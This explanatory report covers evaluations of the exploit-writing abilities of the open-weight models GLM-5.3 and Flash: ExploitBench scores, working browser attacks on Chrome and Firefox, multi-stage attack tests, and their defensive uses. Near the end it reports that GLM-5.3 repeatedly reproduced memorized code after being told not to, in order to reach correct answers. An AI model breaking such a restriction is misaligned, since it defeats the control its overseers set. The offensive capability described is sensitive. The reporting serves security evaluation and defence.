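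ExploitBench, the test of exploit writing, has 41 tasks based on known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The test runs the model's exploit and awards up to 16 points for the control it gains, with all 16 going to an exploit that can make V8 run any code the attacker chooses. Scores are percentages, so Zhipu's 54.4 for GLM-5.3 is an average of about 8.7 points per task, and Mythos 5's 78.0 is about 12.5.

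ExploitBench runs V8 alone, without Chrome's other protections, including a sandbox that confines a web page's code. Even a full score therefore does not show that a model can carry out a complete attack on Chrome.

### Which model each tester examined

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, published its assessment on 17 September 2026. Anthropic published its own on 29 September. The security research firm Irregular, Japan's AI Safety Institute and Epoch AI published results at the end of October.

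| Tester | Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | ExploitBench, best of three attempts per task | About 9.8 of 16 points |
| Anthropic | GLM-5.3 | ExploitBench, 410 attempts | 50 successes |
| Anthropic | **Flash** | Attack on Chrome | Working attack for US$20.40 |
| Irregular | GLM-5.3 | 13 simulated attacks with several stages | 3 completed at least once |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | GLM-5.3 | ExploitBench, one attempt per task | 8.34 of 16 points |
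| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Attacks on recent versions of Firefox and Chrome | All six Firefox versions, no success on Chrome |

### Flash's attack on Chrome

Flash's attack was reliable and cost US$20.40 at Zhipu's API prices, according to Le Fil IA. That site's AI agents summarised a report from another news site, The Decoder, and published the summary without human review, so the details may be wrong.

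The price is low mainly because Flash's tokens are cheap. With the mix of tokens in the coding session priced earlier, US$20.40 buys about 430 million tokens, enough for 140 such sessions. The same tokens would cost about US$180 on GLM-5.3. At the 52 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measured on Zhipu's service, one copy of Flash would need more than two days just to write the output. The US$20.40 may also leave out failed attempts and the work of the people who set up the test.

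Epoch AI had less success with the stronger GLM-5.3. Epoch spent about US$100,000 on attacks against Chrome, and none of them worked (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). Both results could be right if Anthropic gave Flash an easier target, such as an older version of the browser or one without all its protections.

Success against an easier target would not be surprising. In the Japanese institute's test, Claude Opus 4.8 reached ExploitBench's highest level on one of 41 tasks, and Flash roughly matches Opus 4.8 at coding. A model of that class can therefore occasionally write a serious exploit, and Flash's low prices mean an attacker can afford many attempts.

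Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Zhipu's, so it benefits if customers think open models are dangerous. Nvidia has a commercial interest on the other side because it sells the chips that run open models. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called for more open US models.

The software developer jyn warned about Flash before Anthropic did. A week after the release, jyn wrote in *a year to fix security* that cheap models capable of dangerous hacking were now available to anyone. In an update on 30 September, jyn noted Anthropic's financial motive but agreed with its warning. Other testers can download the same weights and check Anthropic's result, but none appears to have published such a test of Flash.

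### How well GLM-5.3 writes exploits

In the Japanese institute's first run, GLM-5.3 scored only 0.61 of 16 points, below GLM-5.2's 2.80. According to the records, GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for grading on 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute then changed three harness settings that controlled whether the model used reasoning and could see its earlier reasoning. After the change, GLM-5.3 submitted work on every task and its score rose to 8.34, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37.

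| Model | Average score, out of 16 | Tasks at the highest of five levels | Tasks at the third level or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |

GLM-5.3's final score is close to the 8.7 that Zhipu reported, which is good evidence that Zhipu did not exaggerate. The first run shows that a model can score far below its actual abilities when the harness is unsuitable. The institute warns that a model may have an ability that one set of test conditions fails to reveal.

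The whole run took 74 hours and would have cost US$679 at list prices, or about US$17 per task. The total works out to about US$85 for each of the eight tasks on which GLM-5.3 reached the highest level.

CAISI's score of about 9.8 is higher partly because CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI found that GLM-5.3 had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model.

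In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%), against 56 (13.7%) for Claude Mythos Preview. Random error is about 1.6 percentage points for each model, so the test cannot show which is better. These rates are probably low because Anthropic counted only the most serious outcomes. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 got V8 to run code of its choice on seven of 41 tasks (17%).

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and restricted it to selected defenders because of its hacking abilities. Less than five months later, anyone could download a model that did about as well on this test. The newer Mythos 5 was far ahead of GLM-5.3 in Zhipu's comparison.

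All these results come from tests on flaws that were already public. GLM-5.3's training data may have included analyses, fixes or even exploits for them, and the Japanese institute could not tell how much of the results came from recall and how much from reasoning.

### Longer attacks and complete browsers

Real attacks usually have several stages, so Irregular tests models on 13 simulated scenarios based on real incidents. The model has to choose its approach, coordinate steps that depend on one another and recover when something fails. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. It still trails the leading closed models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers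 say* (2026).

Irregular also hid flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used code memorized from training. In some runs this gave it an early clue, while in others it only supported what the model had already found. GLM-5.3 should therefore do worse on company code that has never been public. Closed models also use memorized code in these tests, so this is as much a problem with the tests as with GLM-5.3.

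Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could use published security fixes to attack complete browsers whose users had not yet received those fixes. The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, visiting a web page was enough to expose files on the user's computer.

Each attack cost about US$1,000 in computing and took between 12 and 48 hours. That is roughly 12 times the Japanese institute's cost for each top-level result against V8 alone, which suggests how much harder a complete browser is to attack. Epoch AI spent more than US$100,000 on the Firefox research as a whole, including building a realistic test environment. An attacker would have some of these setup costs too, so a first attack would cost more than the US$1,000 needed for each additional one.

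GLM-5.3's safeguards proved weak in the tests by Anthropic, Irregular and Epoch AI.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities. GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Government testers found a similar gap for GLM-5.2. CAISI judged it about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) agreed on narrow tasks but found GLM-5.2 closer to the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. It put the overall gap at four to seven months. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

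AISI's two estimates suggest that open models are catching up. Epoch AI's figure for GLM-5.3 doesn't show whether this has continued, because it comes from a different set of tests. GLM-5.3 may also have lost its lead among open models. Ament and colleagues wrote in October that early results suggested Kimi K3.1 Pro might be better at this kind of work, and Kimi's weights came out five days later.

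### Whether anyone has used the models in real attacks

On 6 October, Nathan Lambert argued in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* that the warnings had been exaggerated. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, no serious attack had been publicly traced to it. He thought that even if Mythos Preview had become open in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected that existing trends would have sped up, with more security incidents, but that no new kind of danger would have emerged.

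Lambert returned to the question later that month. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaws, including some in the programming language PHP and the coding platform GitLab, that people had started calling "Black October". He still largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it", and he conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a period of expensive and difficult repairs. He also pointed out that finding an exploit doesn't by itself cause harm, because an exploit is only one step in an attack.

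According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), the researchers who reported the PHP flaws had used models from OpenAI and Google. The flaws are therefore not evidence against open models in particular.

Lambert's evidence is stronger on the scale of the harm than on whether criminals use GLM-5.3. People would notice if hospitals and banks kept failing, whichever model the attackers had used. But smaller attacks could easily go untraced, because Zhipu cannot monitor downloaded copies. Five and a half weeks was also a short time for attackers to plan and carry out an attack and for investigators to identify the model.

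There is some evidence that criminals use open models. According to 日本時事新聞, the Japanese institute mentions reports that attackers installed an open-weight model on cloud servers they had broken into.

Official warnings became more urgent in the following weeks. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported that in November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used cheap open models or bought illicit access to closed ones. They used known techniques, and the agency said good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks. Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) reported that on 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure dating back to at least October.

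Neither warning appears to name GLM-5.3 or Flash. The rise began soon after Flash's release, and Flash fits the British description of a cheap open model, but so do several other models, including DeepSeek's. The warnings weaken Lambert's argument that little had changed, though they are consistent with his prediction of an acceleration.

### What defenders gain

Of the 2,436 flaws that Zhipu says it and its partners found with GLM-5.3, 1,097 were of medium to high severity and some were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports that they include flaws in Android, Windows, macOS and widely used messaging apps.

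These finds are better evidence of practical value than CyberGym results because the flaws were new. However, the embargo kept outsiders from checking most of them, and Zhipu has not shown how much of the work the model did without its partners' experts. For comparison, Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

Zhipu also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*. Baptista and Chen report that the company argues small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools, rather than a few closed-model companies deciding who gets them. Price supports that argument, because a volunteer who maintains a small program may not qualify for a restricted model but could afford to scan the code with Flash or GLM-5.3.

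All the attacks on the most recent Firefox versions relied on a previously unknown flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the version released on 27 October. The fix should make similar attacks harder.

Finding a flaw helps only if users get the fix before an attacker can exploit the flaw. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, then releasing them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but GLM-5.3 built an attack in less than two days. jyn also expects installing the fixes to be harder than finding the flaws.

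Test results can also help a company decide what to fix first. Security teams usually rank flaws by severity and by whether attackers already exploit them. The Japanese institute proposes also considering whether an available AI model has exploited the flaw in a test. If GLM-5.3 has done so, and the company runs the affected version on a server that outsiders can reach, that fix should move up the list. The institute has not yet tested whether this leads to better decisions.

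Companies that use GLM-5.3 for defence also need to limit what it can do. In another of Irregular's tests, researchers told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. Irregular advises companies to check how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more access. A security agent, for example, might be allowed to examine a customer database but not to copy or change it.
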